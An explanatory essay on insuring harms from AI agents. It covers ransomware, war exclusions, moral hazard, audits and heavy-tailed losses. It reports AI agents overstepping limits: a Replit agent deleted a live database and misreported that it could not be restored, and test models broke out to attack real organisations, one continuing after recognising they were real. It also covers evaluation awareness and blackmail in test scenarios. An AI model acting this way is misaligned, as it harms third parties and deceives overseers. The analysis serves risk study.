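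After a ransomware attack, a cyber insurer can normally choose between paying the ransom and paying to rebuild the data. If rebuilding would cost $600,000 and the ransom is $250,000, paying the ransom may save the insurer $350,000, provided the key works and the payment is legal. In this attack, there was no such choice. Artzt and deVadoss point out that the cost falls instead on the coverage for lost data and interrupted business. That coverage is standard, so the attack doesn't make the loss uninsurable, but similar attacks would raise the average claim from firms without good backups.

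The effect on the number of attacks could be greater. Clark concludes that someone who can pay to run an agent no longer needs the skill to run ransomware. This is a forecast, because Sysdig had seen only one victim at the time, and the company sells protection against such attacks. The forecast is plausible because none of the individual steps was new and the attack on the database exploited weaknesses that had been public for years.

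Policy limits and exposure mapping can also contain losses from cheap, simultaneous attacks on firms with the same weakness. Artzt and deVadoss therefore go too far in fearing that these losses will exceed what any single pool of premiums can absorb. An insurer can also require applicants to fix old weaknesses. That would have helped here, though attackers who meet better defences will look for newer flaws.

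### NotPetya and the war exclusion

Insurers have tried to avoid covering the largest deliberate attacks by excluding war from their policies. The NotPetya malware of 2017 showed how hard it is to apply such an exclusion to cyberattacks. The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and the US and British governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack.

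New Jersey courts sided with Merck, first in a ruling made public in January 2022 and again on appeal in May 2023. The appeals court ruled that the exclusion required some kind of military action, so it didn't apply to an attack that reached a drug company through accounting software. The insurers still in the case settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear it. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022.

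Lloyd's of London responded by requiring clearer exclusions in standalone cyber policies from March 2023. The policies had to exclude war and state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. Insurers can still cover the theft of one firm's data by a foreign intelligence service. The exclusions are mainly meant to remove losses that could bankrupt insurers, but they also remove some shared-cause losses and catastrophes.

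To rely on the exclusion, an insurer needs to know who was behind the attack. Model wording from the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body, gives most weight to what the government of the affected country concludes. Until that government decides, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference. A company that has lost its computers may wait a long time for an official conclusion. The US and Britain took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya.

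AI agents will probably make attacks harder to attribute. Investigators often recognise a group by its tools and habits, but criminals and spies who use the same model may leave similar traces. CyberScoop reported that researchers in the Sysdig case found no overlap with any known ransomware group or state. If the damage had been large enough for the exclusion to matter, the insurer would have had little evidence for invoking it.

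### When the agent does the harm

In other cases no criminal is involved, and the harm comes from how an agent carries out its task. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out the product. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

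Ignoring the freeze on changes doesn't prove that the agent was trying to do harm. It later produced text saying that it had panicked, which is weak evidence about why it ran the command. A liability insurer would not need to settle the agent's motive, because fortuity depends on Replit's state of mind rather than the agent's, and Replit neither wanted nor expected the deletion.

The incidents of 2026 involved more determined behaviour. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a test of hacking ability and were looking for the answers, which they found in one of Hugging Face's live databases. OpenAI had deliberately made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The company described the models as "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow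 testing goal".

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six runs. The models were instructed to break into a fictional target, and Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company.

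The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, obtained passwords and several hundred rows of one company's data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
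- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

In August, Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models and also blamed an error by Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. CBS News reported that Irregular described this as the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and said it involved no escape from a secure environment. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive that the case raised fundamental questions about the company's safeguards. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026), published the same day as Meta's disclosure, described further cases, including an agent that used fake identities to plant malware.

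Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued goals of their own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the details mostly support it, because the models were doing the kind of thing they had been asked to do in the test, but to the wrong people. Opus 4.7 is the exception that should worry an insurer most, because it understood the situation correctly and still didn't stop.

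These companies were testing powerful models without the usual safeguards, so six runs in 141,006 can't be used as a claims rate for ordinary deployers. Nobody reported any damage, but a cyber policy can pay for an investigation even if it finds none, and all three victims in Anthropic's case had reason to investigate.

### Accident, employee's wrong, product defect or hack?

The law has no settled category for harm that an agent does in pursuit of its goal. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) describe several ways US law could hold someone liable. They expect developers and providers to bear most of the liability for misaligned systems. Users could also be liable if they knew, or should have known, that a system was unsuited to the job.

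The most familiar basis for a claim is negligence, meaning that a firm failed to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. A court would treat the agent's act as an accident that the firm should have prevented, which fits liability insurance well. But victims often cannot recover purely financial losses through negligence, and most of the harm that agents do is financial, so many claims will depend on contracts instead.

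An employer is also liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents. A deployer would then owe compensation whenever its agent did something that would be wrongful if a person did it. Insurers could still cover this liability, because the agent's purpose would not be the deployer's, but they would receive more claims and charge more.

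If a court applies product liability law to the agent, the victim can hold the seller liable without proving carelessness. The victim still has to show a defect in the design, manufacture or warnings, and may first have to establish that the software is a product. An agent that obeys its user and ignores everybody else's interests might be working as designed, so the victim would need to argue that the design was unreasonably dangerous.

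Whether the act counts as a hack depends on whose policy is in question. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion by an outsider, which is what cyber insurance is for, and it makes little difference that no person chose the target. The answer is less clear for a firm whose own agent misbehaves. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes private data. As with the deleted database, no outside hacker is involved.

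Leung and colleagues raise the same doubt about prompt injection. The attacker may never touch the firm's computers, so the insurer could dispute whether there was "unauthorized access". An insurer could avoid that dispute by covering any harmful action that exceeds the permissions the firm gave its agent, whether or not an attacker prompted it.

Even a clear policy might not protect a firm that ignored a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to suspicious activity by its agents. The staff on call decided the test could continue. An insurer could argue that OpenAI expected harm from then on. The argument looks weak if staff thought the activity was confined to OpenAI's own network, but it would be much stronger if they had known the agents were attacking another company. A firm that logs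 everything its agents do will also create evidence of what it knew.

### The comparison with dishonest employees

Employee dishonesty insurance seems to be a useful model, since it already covers deliberate harm from inside a firm. If a bookkeeper deliberately moves $200,000 of her employer's money into her own account, the insurer pays the employer, who didn't intend the loss. Insurers have sold this cover for generations, and they ask about controls that would also suit AI agents, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments.

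However, the existing policies would leave many agent losses uncovered. Standard US forms define an employee as a natural person, and they mostly pay for stolen money and property, which a deleted database is not. Some older forms also require proof that the employee meant to cause the loss and to benefit from it, which makes little sense for an agent with no money of its own. The policies cover only the employer's own losses, so a customer harmed by the agent would need to claim under the employer's separate liability policy.

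An insurer could rewrite those terms, but other differences between employees and agents would remain. Most employees are honest partly because they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and an insurer that pays a claim can try to recover the money from the thief. It can't recover money from an agent. It could pursue the model provider, but the provider may well have disclaimed responsibility in its contract.

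Thousands of firms can also use copies of the same agent, whereas dishonest bookkeepers at different firms are mostly unconnected. Insurance against employee dishonesty usually stops covering an employee as soon as the employer learns that he has done something dishonest. When a provider announces that its model has attacked another company, every deployer of that model has arguably learned the same thing about its own agent. A literal reading of the condition could therefore end cover for all of them on the same day. If the insurer instead treats each copy as a new employee, it will continue to insure a known danger.

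A workable policy would have to define the agent by its model version, instructions and permissions. It could then give deployers a fixed period after a serious incident to install a fix or restrict the agent's access. The comparison with employees is useful for designing controls and for showing that deliberate acts needn't rule out cover, but it is a poor guide to setting premiums.

### Agents that recognise a test

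If an agent can tell that it is being tested, an insurer that relies on the results may set the wrong price. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured this ability by showing models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a lot since then.

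An agent's ability to recognise a test matters to an insurer only if it changes what the agent does. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, given a chance to blackmail someone in an artificial scenario, did so in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The researchers didn't control which of these the model stated, so the comparison can't prove that the belief caused the difference.

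Suppose an agent recognises 80% of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. It can fail only in the other 20%. If s is the share of tests it recognises, then

measured failure rate = (1 − s) × true failure rate

A measured rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore means a true rate of 0.001 ÷ 0.2, or 5 in 1,000. Running more tests doesn't correct the underestimate, because it only measures the lower rate more precisely.

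The table applies this to the pool of 1,000 deployers. The insurer used the measured rate to estimate a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, and claims rise in proportion to the true rate.

| Share of tests recognised | True failures per 1,000 tasks | Expected claims a year | Premium needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | $15,600 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 | about $30,000 |
| 80% | 5 | 50 | about $74,000 |
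| 95% | 20 | 200 | about $290,000 |

If the agents recognise 80% of tests as tests, an insurer that charges $15,600 and holds enough to pay 19 claims would be $31 million short in an average year. If the insurer suspects this and charges $74,000, deployers with reliable agents will refuse to pay.

This is close to a worst case, because an agent can't avoid a mistake just by noticing that it is in a test. Suppose that nine-tenths of the measured failures are ordinary errors, which happen equally often in real use, and one-tenth are harmful choices, which are five times as common in real use because the agent avoids them when it recognises a test. The true rate is then 0.9 + (0.1 × 5) = 1.4 in 1,000, and the premium needs to rise by around 40% instead of almost fivefold. Ordinary errors probably cause most routine losses, but the hidden failures may include the most expensive ones.

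The 2026 incidents also suggest that an agent doesn't always behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5 did more harm because it mistook the real internet for a simulation. In the blackmail scenario, a model that suspected a test had reason to behave well, but in a hacking exercise it had to attack to succeed. A model that makes Mythos 5's mistake while working for a customer could do damage that its makers never saw in tests. An insurer therefore can't adjust every test score by the same factor, or even in the same direction.

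### Monitoring, permissions and incident data

The best reply to these doubts is that an insurer doesn't have to rely on tests alone, because software can monitor an agent at work and block harmful actions. If it blocks four out of five, a true failure rate of 5 in 1,000 falls back to 1 in 1,000. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in all three of its incidents. That is encouraging for ordinary deployers, though it is Anthropic's own assessment. Alerts also don't prevent harm if the people who receive them let the agent continue, as OpenAI's experience in June shows.

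Narrow permissions are more dependable because they work whatever the agent is trying to do. If an agent can issue refunds of up to $200 and no more than 50 a day, it can lose at most $10,000 a day, even if a criminal controls it completely. The limits have to hold, and those in the 2026 test environments did not. OpenAI's models broke through their limits, and Anthropic's limits existed only in the prompt. An insurer should have someone try to get past a limit before giving a discount for it.

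Records from real use can correct a misleading test score. If the failure rate in tests is 1 in 1,000, an insurer should expect about ten failures in 10,000 real tasks. If it finds 50, it will know something is wrong long before it has enough claims to set a price. But this only works if someone checks the records. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. The two victims it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything, so neither would have made a claim.

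## How do policyholders take advantage of what insurers cannot see?

A policyholder usually knows more than its insurer about what its agent can do, and it can give the agent new powers after the insurer has set the price. An insurer that wants to read the agent's records depends on the policyholder to keep them and hand them over, and the policyholder may have reasons not to.

### Moral hazard and a $6,000 safeguard

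Suppose a deployer faces a 2% chance each year of a $1 million loss. It could cut that chance to 1% by spending $6,000 a year to have a person approve every deletion and large payment. This safeguard lowers the expected annual loss by $10,000, so it is worth the $6,000. Whether the deployer pays for it depends on the deployer's insurance.

| The deployer's cover | What the safeguard saves the deployer | Does it buy the safeguard? |
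|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Flat premium, deployer bears half of the loss | $5,000 | No |
| Flat premium, deployer bears 70% of the loss | $7,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, $10,000 cheaper with the safeguard | $10,000 | Yes |

Suppose a safeguard costs $6,000 and reduces the deployer's expected loss by $10,000. If the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, the deployer will buy it only if the policy leaves the deployer to bear more than 60% of any loss. Few firms would want a policy that left them to pay $600,000 of a $1 million loss.

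The standard analysis, Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979), separates the case where the insurer observes the policyholder's care from the case where it does not. Arnott and Stiglitz explain that when the insurer sees the accident but not the precautions, it can't make the payout depend on them, and the policyholder will normally take less care than would be best for society. The last row of the table therefore works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is there.

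Deployers who skip the safeguard eventually pay for the extra claims through higher premiums. If nobody in the pool of 1,000 has the safeguard, the insurer will receive about 20 claims a year instead of ten, and will eventually charge each firm about $30,000 instead of $15,600. Each firm saves $6,000 by not buying the safeguard but pays over $14,000 more for insurance. They would all be better off if they all had it, but a firm that buys it and can't prove it to the insurer gets no discount.

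Trout expects moral hazard to be worse in liability insurance than in first-party insurance, because policyholders who suffer an accident themselves usually bear some losses that no policy covers. If an agent deletes its deployer's own database, the deployer loses weeks of staff time as well as data. If the agent breaks into a stranger's system instead, a fully insured deployer may lose very little. Harm to the deployer's customers falls in between, because they can take their business elsewhere.

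### Adverse selection among deployers

Moral hazard concerns what firms do once they have cover, while adverse selection concerns which firms buy it. The classic paper on adverse selection is Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976).

Suppose half of all deployers have a 0.5% chance of a $1 million loss and the other half have a 1.5% chance. Their expected losses are $5,000 and $15,000. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average, $10,000 (leaving out expenses and capital). The safer firms would pay at most $8,000, so they leave. Each remaining firm pays $10,000 but costs the insurer $15,000 on average, so the insurer has to raise the price to $15,000. The safer firms go without insurance, even though they would have paid more than the $5,000 it costs to cover them.

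Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that insurers can win back some of these firms by offering two policies and letting buyers choose. Suppose, as in the theory Gollier sets out, that the burden of bearing a risk rises with the square of the amount at stake. To get full cover, the safer firms would pay up to $3,000 more than their expected loss, and the riskier firms up to $9,000 more. The insurer offers full cover for $15,000 or, for $1,800, a policy that pays 36% of any loss.

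The cheap policy covers 36% of a loss. A riskier firm that bought it would pay $1,800 and bear an average of $9,600 in losses, which together come to $3,600 less than full cover costs. But the firm would also carry 64% of the risk, a burden equivalent to about $3,700 (0.64² × $9,000), so it keeps full cover. Safer firms buy the cheap policy at a fair price, but must pay $640,000 themselves if their agent causes a loss. If the policy covered much more than 36%, the riskier firms would switch to it.

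This theory assumes that firms know how risky they are. Trout and colleagues cite two surveys that suggest firms know more about this than insurers do. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in the other survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. This gap is weak evidence at best, because the surveys asked different people and "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature".

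Insurance can also attract more careful buyers. Trout cites evidence that people who buy more insurance against natural disasters tend to take more precautions, apparently because they worry more. Overconfident people buy too little. If firms behave similarly, the deployers that apply for AI cover may be more careful than those that don't. Jia and colleagues' survey of insurance buyers suggested the opposite. Without published claims records, nobody can tell which effect is stronger for agents.

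### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay what a court says it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how this affects the firm's incentives.

An AI developer worth $10 billion might have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $200 million safeguard would halve that chance, which would reduce society's expected losses by 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million. But the developer can't lose more than $10 billion, so its own expected losses would fall by only 0.5% of that, or $50 million, and it wouldn't buy the safeguard. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer were worth more than $40 billion.

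The same thing happens on a small scale. For a software company with $200,000 in assets, cutting the chance of a $1 million loss from 2% to 1% saves only $2,000 on average, because its creditors and victims bear the rest. So it won't buy the $6,000 safeguard from the earlier example, even if it is uninsured. It is also unlikely to pay $15,600 a year for insurance to protect $200,000, so the firms least able to pay for a routine loss may go uninsured. A large company can put itself in a similar position by running its agents through a subsidiary that owns very little.

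Trout, citing the economist Randolph Beard, notes that limited assets can also make safety cheaper, because a firm can no longer lose in a lawsuit the money it has spent on precautions. For the $10 billion developer, this is worth 0.5% of $200 million, or $1 million, too little to change its decision. The effect matters only when harm is much more likely.

Trout originally thought the main distortion in the AI industry was judgment-proofness, meaning that a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes, but he changed his mind. He takes $20 billion as the most insurers could cover for one company, and finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, while many AI startups could not. His figures for the startups are from 2025 and are now well out of date. He also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold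 $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

That argument is reasonable for a $20 billion loss but weaker for a larger one. A company worth $50 billion can pay $20 billion but is still judgment-proof against a $100 billion loss. Insurance would only partly correct this. With $20 billion of cover, the developer in the example and its insurer would together have $30 billion at stake. Halving the chance of disaster would then be worth $150 million to them, still less than the safeguard costs. Lawmakers could require such firms to insure, but *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe their level of care and less careful when they can't.

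### Racing between developers

Trout thinks competition distorts developers' decisions at least as much as limited assets do. A developer worth $50 billion would gain $250 million from the safeguard in the last example, so it would pay the $200 million price. But if the safeguard also delays a new model by a month, and customers worth $100 million switch to a rival, the total cost rises to $300 million and the developer skips it. If every developer waited a month, none would lose customers to the others, and each would find the safeguard worth buying.

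Competition encourages developers to fix problems that customers notice, such as hallucinations and broken code, because fixing them increases sales. It discourages spending on preventing rare catastrophes, because a developer can spend heavily on prevention and have nothing to show customers. Trout's evidence that developers neglect such risks includes press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measured researchers' preferences rather than company spending, but the result is consistent with these incentives.

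An insurer doesn't compete to release models, so it has no reason to rush. If one insurer covered all the leading developers, it could require the same month of testing from each. With several insurers, a developer could choose the insurer that required the least testing. Insurers also need to be wary of the most confident applicants. Trout points out that the company willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

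### What changes after the policy starts

An application form describes an agent as it is on the day the deployer applies. Even if the insurer prices the authority that the deployer has delegated to the agent, as Zhu advises, the deployer can easily widen that authority later. Suppose the deployer of the refund agent, which could lose at most $10,000 a day, is happy with the results and raises the limits from 50 refunds a day of up to $200 each to 500 a day of up to $2,000 each. The agent can now lose $1 million in a day. The deployer may not intend to cheat, but it saves on staff while the insurer carries a hundred times the daily exposure for the same premium.

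A change of model can have a similar effect. Suppose a deployer saves $6,000 a year by moving to a cheaper model, and its chance of a $1 million loss rises from 1% to 2%. It has made the same choice as the firm that declines the safeguard, but after the insurer priced the policy. If the provider replaces the model without asking, the deployer has done nothing wrong, so this isn't moral hazard, but the insurer's price is just as out of date.

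Employees' unapproved use of agents is hard for an insurer to discover because the firm may not know about it either. A manager who tells the insurer that her firm uses no coding agents may believe it. She also has little reason to check, because she would have to declare any agents she found, and the premium would probably go up.

Firms can also keep quiet about near-misses. Suppose a reviewer stops an agent from deleting a customer's database. There is no claim, so the insurer hears about it only if the firm reports it. Reporting it might raise the firm's next premium, and a customer who sued over a later deletion could use the report to show that the firm knew of the danger. Trout and colleagues want the US government to run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on NASA's for aviation. Anonymity should bring in more reports. Insurers would learn from them which dangers are common,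 but not which of their own policyholders had the near-misses.

### Deductibles and shared losses

The simplest remedy is to leave the policyholder with part of the loss. Deductibles work well against small, frequent losses, which the deployer then pays in full, but they do little about large ones. With a $10,000 deductible, cutting the chance of a $1 million loss by one percentage point saves the deployer $100 on average, so it won't spend $6,000 to do so.

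The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that a deductible is just the absence of insurance. Trout agrees up to a point, but argues that even small deductibles can change behaviour more than their size implies, since people don't respond to costs in proportion. That seems more likely for an individual than for a company that weighs a $6,000 bill against $100. Raising a deductible beyond what a firm can pay also adds little incentive, so the software company with $200,000 in assets would treat a $600,000 deductible much like a $200,000 one.

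An insurer can instead pay a fixed percentage of every loss. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, noted that doctors had almost complete cover, although economic theory predicted that they would have to share their losses. Her explanation is that an insurer has less incentive to defend a doctor in court if the doctor shares the loss.

Suppose a customer claims $1 million over something an agent did, and a $500,000 legal defence has a 60% chance of defeating the claim. An insurer that must pay the whole claim expects the defence to save it $600,000, so it contests the claim. If the deployer bears 60% of the loss, the insurer expects to save only $240,000, less than the defence costs, and would rather settle, with the deployer paying most of the settlement. The two could share the legal costs in the same proportion, but they would still have to agree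 on when to settle. This problem could be common with agents, because it is often unclear whether the deployer, the developer or the model provider was at fault.

### Conditions and refused claims

If the insurer makes the safeguard a condition of the policy, it can offer full cover without losing the deployer's care. It doesn't need to inspect everyone. It can wait for a loss, investigate, and refuse to pay if the safeguard wasn't in place. A deployer without the safeguard has a 2% chance of a $1 million loss. If the insurer detects the breach and refuses the claim in a share d of such cases, skipping the safeguard costs the deployer an average of

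0.02 × d × $1,000,000 = $20,000 × d

This exceeds $6,000 once d is above 30%, so the safeguard would be worth buying if the insurer caught even a third of the breaches.

Refusing to pay claims has a serious drawback in liability insurance, because the victim may go unpaid. It also does little to deter judgment-proof firms. The company with $200,000 in assets would lose at most $4,000 on average by skipping the safeguard, even if the insurer refused every claim. Courts generally read unclear policy terms in the policyholder's favour, so an insurer may be unable to enforce a condition such as "appropriate human oversight". If the insurer can enforce it, a careful firm has to worry that a trivial breach will be used to refuse a large claim, which makes the policy worth less to the firm.

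Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured technical report on what went wrong before they settle a major claim, which would help them detect breaches and learn from the loss. The policyholder's lawyers may resist, since anyone else who sues could use a frank report. According to research that Trout cites, cyber insurers have themselves hired lawyers who kept damaging findings hidden, which reduced liability but left firms less able to fix the weakness.

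### Audits, and what METR saw at Anthropic

An audit can find a missing safeguard before anyone gets hurt, but it costs money. If the insurer audits one deployer in ten each year, the penalty for a missing safeguard has to exceed $60,000 to outweigh the $6,000 a deployer saves by leaving it out. That is about four times the premium, and insurers usually just raise the price or cancel the policy.

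How much an auditor can learn depends on what the company shows it. For example, METR, an independent evaluator, published an assessment in November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was not paid for the work, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

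METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the private version added. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

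If a policy raised the premium when the speed-up reached two, an insurer with the public version would have charged the lower price and not investigated further. The private version would have given it good reason to ask for the underlying data.

Outsiders still can't see most of that data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

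An insurer doesn't need the evidence to be public, as long as the developer shares it with the insurer. But when a managing general agent such as AIUC writes the policy, the insurers that carry the risk need access too. Otherwise they, like METR's readers, can't see all the evidence, and they have far more money at stake. Anthropic's reason for the redactions would also apply to an insurer that covered several developers, since it would hold all their secrets.

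Access also left METR with some uncertainty. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to test. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. The assessment measured the pace of research, not the chance of an accident, so it is evidence about access but of little use for pricing a policy.

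An inspector with access can still reach a different conclusion from the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. METR could only publish its disagreement, whereas an insurer that reached the same view could charge more or decline cover.

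Audits this deep are realistic for leading developers, but most deployers will get a questionnaire and perhaps an automated test. METR's work amounts to roughly half a year for one person, which at a salary of $200,000 comes to over $100,000. That is almost seven times the $15,600 premium in the pool of 1,000, but less than 1% of the premium for a developer that bought $500 million of catastrophe cover at the 6% to 10% rate Trout expects. People in the industry also told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million.

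### Usage monitoring

Monitoring is cheaper than an audit and continues after the policy starts. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get usage figures from model providers, along with help checking that policyholders' safeguards remain in place. If an agent's workload rises tenfold in March, the insurer could find out and raise the premium in April instead of at renewal.

Monitoring may also reduce adverse selection, because firms that expect to look safe have a reason to volunteer for it. Jin and Vasserman, cited by Trout, found that safer US drivers were more likely to accept monitoring by car insurers in return for a possible discount, and that these drivers then became about 30% safer. A deployer that refuses monitoring may be hiding risks, or it may just want to keep its customers' data private.

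A model provider can't see everything the insurer needs to know. It can count requests and identify the model version, but it may not know that a deployer has raised a refund limit in its own payment system. It will miss agents that run on downloaded models and employees who use personal accounts. To check permissions, the insurer would need access to the deployer's systems, which many firms will hesitate to give.

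Insurers may also hesitate to monitor policyholders. Courts can hold an insurer liable if it takes on serious safety work for a policyholder and does it badly, and Trout notes that this discourages some insurers from offering it. For example, an insurer that receives an alert at midnight and does nothing until morning could face a lawsuit it would have avoided by not monitoring.

### Where moral hazard is small

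Insurance can't make a firm careless about something it doesn't control. Ge and Zhu build this into their model of AI liability:

total loss = number of users × (loss that effort can reduce + loss that effort cannot change)

In the model, the insurer cannot observe the company's effort, so it chooses a premium and a share of the loss to cover, knowing that the company will then pick whatever effort suits it best. The insurer covers the same share of losses the company can prevent and losses it cannot. A policy that treated the two differently would do better, because it could leave the company with part of the preventable losses and pay the others in full.

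A failure at the model provider mostly belongs in the second group, because the $6,000 safeguard doesn't stop the provider from releasing a faulty update. Fully insuring that failure therefore wouldn't change whether the deployer buys the safeguard. The deployer might still neglect its backup, so the insurer could require a yearly test in which the deployer switches to its second provider and completes a day's work.

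The insurer still has a strong reason to limit this cover, because one provider's failure can cause losses for many policyholders at once. Under a sublimit for provider failures, a deployer recovers less after a failure it couldn't prevent than after a mistake it could have prevented.

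## Who could pay for the largest losses?

A sublimit caps what the insurer pays but doesn't reduce the loss. Whatever the insurer doesn't cover falls on the deployer, the model provider, the victims or the taxpayer, and a large enough loss would bankrupt most companies.

The average loss doesn't show whether an insurer could pay the largest one. Suppose each of the 1,000 deployers has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $10,000 per firm, the same as in the original pool. But the pool will suffer such a loss only about once in 1,000 years, so an insurer that plans to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200 needs no extra capital for it. The insurer could charge about $14,300 per policy, less than the original $15,600. In the year of the loss, it would have $14.3 million in premiums and $10 billion in claims. A low price may therefore mean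 only that the insurer couldn't pay its largest claims.

### Heavy tails

Actuaries often describe very large losses with a Pareto distribution, in which

chance that a loss exceeds x = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss and α, the Pareto exponent, sets how quickly larger losses become rare. Losses above $10 million are 100 times rarer than losses above $1 million if α is 2, but only ten times rarer if α is 1. A distribution with a low α has a heavy tail. In the table, m is $100,000.

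| α | Share of losses above $1 billion | Average loss | Variance | Spread of the average claim when the pool grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | $150,000 | Finite | Falls to 10% |
| 1.5 | 1 in a million | $300,000 | Infinite | Falls to about 22% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 25,000 | $1.1 million | Infinite | Falls to about 66% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 1,600 | Infinite | Infinite | Roughly triples |

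If α is 2 or less, the variance of losses is infinite. The variance an insurer calculates from its own claims keeps jumping up as new record losses arrive, so it can't use the standard deviation to decide how much capital to hold. Pooling still helps, but less as α approaches 1. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is also infinite, so no premium can cover it.

The reason is the size of the largest loss, which is typically around m × n^(1/α) among n losses. Suppose an insurer goes from 1,000 losses to 100,000 and its premium income rises a hundredfold. With α at 3, its largest loss typically rises from $1 million to about $4.6 million. With α at 0.8, it rises more than 300-fold, from about $560 million to about $180 billion, so the insurer becomes less able to cover its largest loss from premiums as it grows.

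*Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) showed that heavy tails can stop a market from forming even when insurers together have enough capital. Sharing heavy-tailed risks can leave each insurer worse off if only a few take part, and helps only when many do. Each insurer therefore stays out unless it expects the others to join.

Real losses are finite, and a policy limit caps each claim, so the insurer's claims have a finite average and variance whatever α is. An insurer that sells $1 million limits can mostly ignore the tail of individual losses, though one cause could still produce thousands of claims. The tail matters to whoever bears the loss above the limit, and to any insurer that a model provider asks for billions of dollars of cover.

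### Thin evidence about agents

Trout and colleagues see signs that extreme losses are becoming more likely. They point to the growth in the sums at stake between the Air Canada and Wolf River cases, and to lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, which they think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. They also cite experiments in which AI systems' capabilities improved faster than their reliability. Another of their examples is Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws unknown to the software's makers. With its help, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

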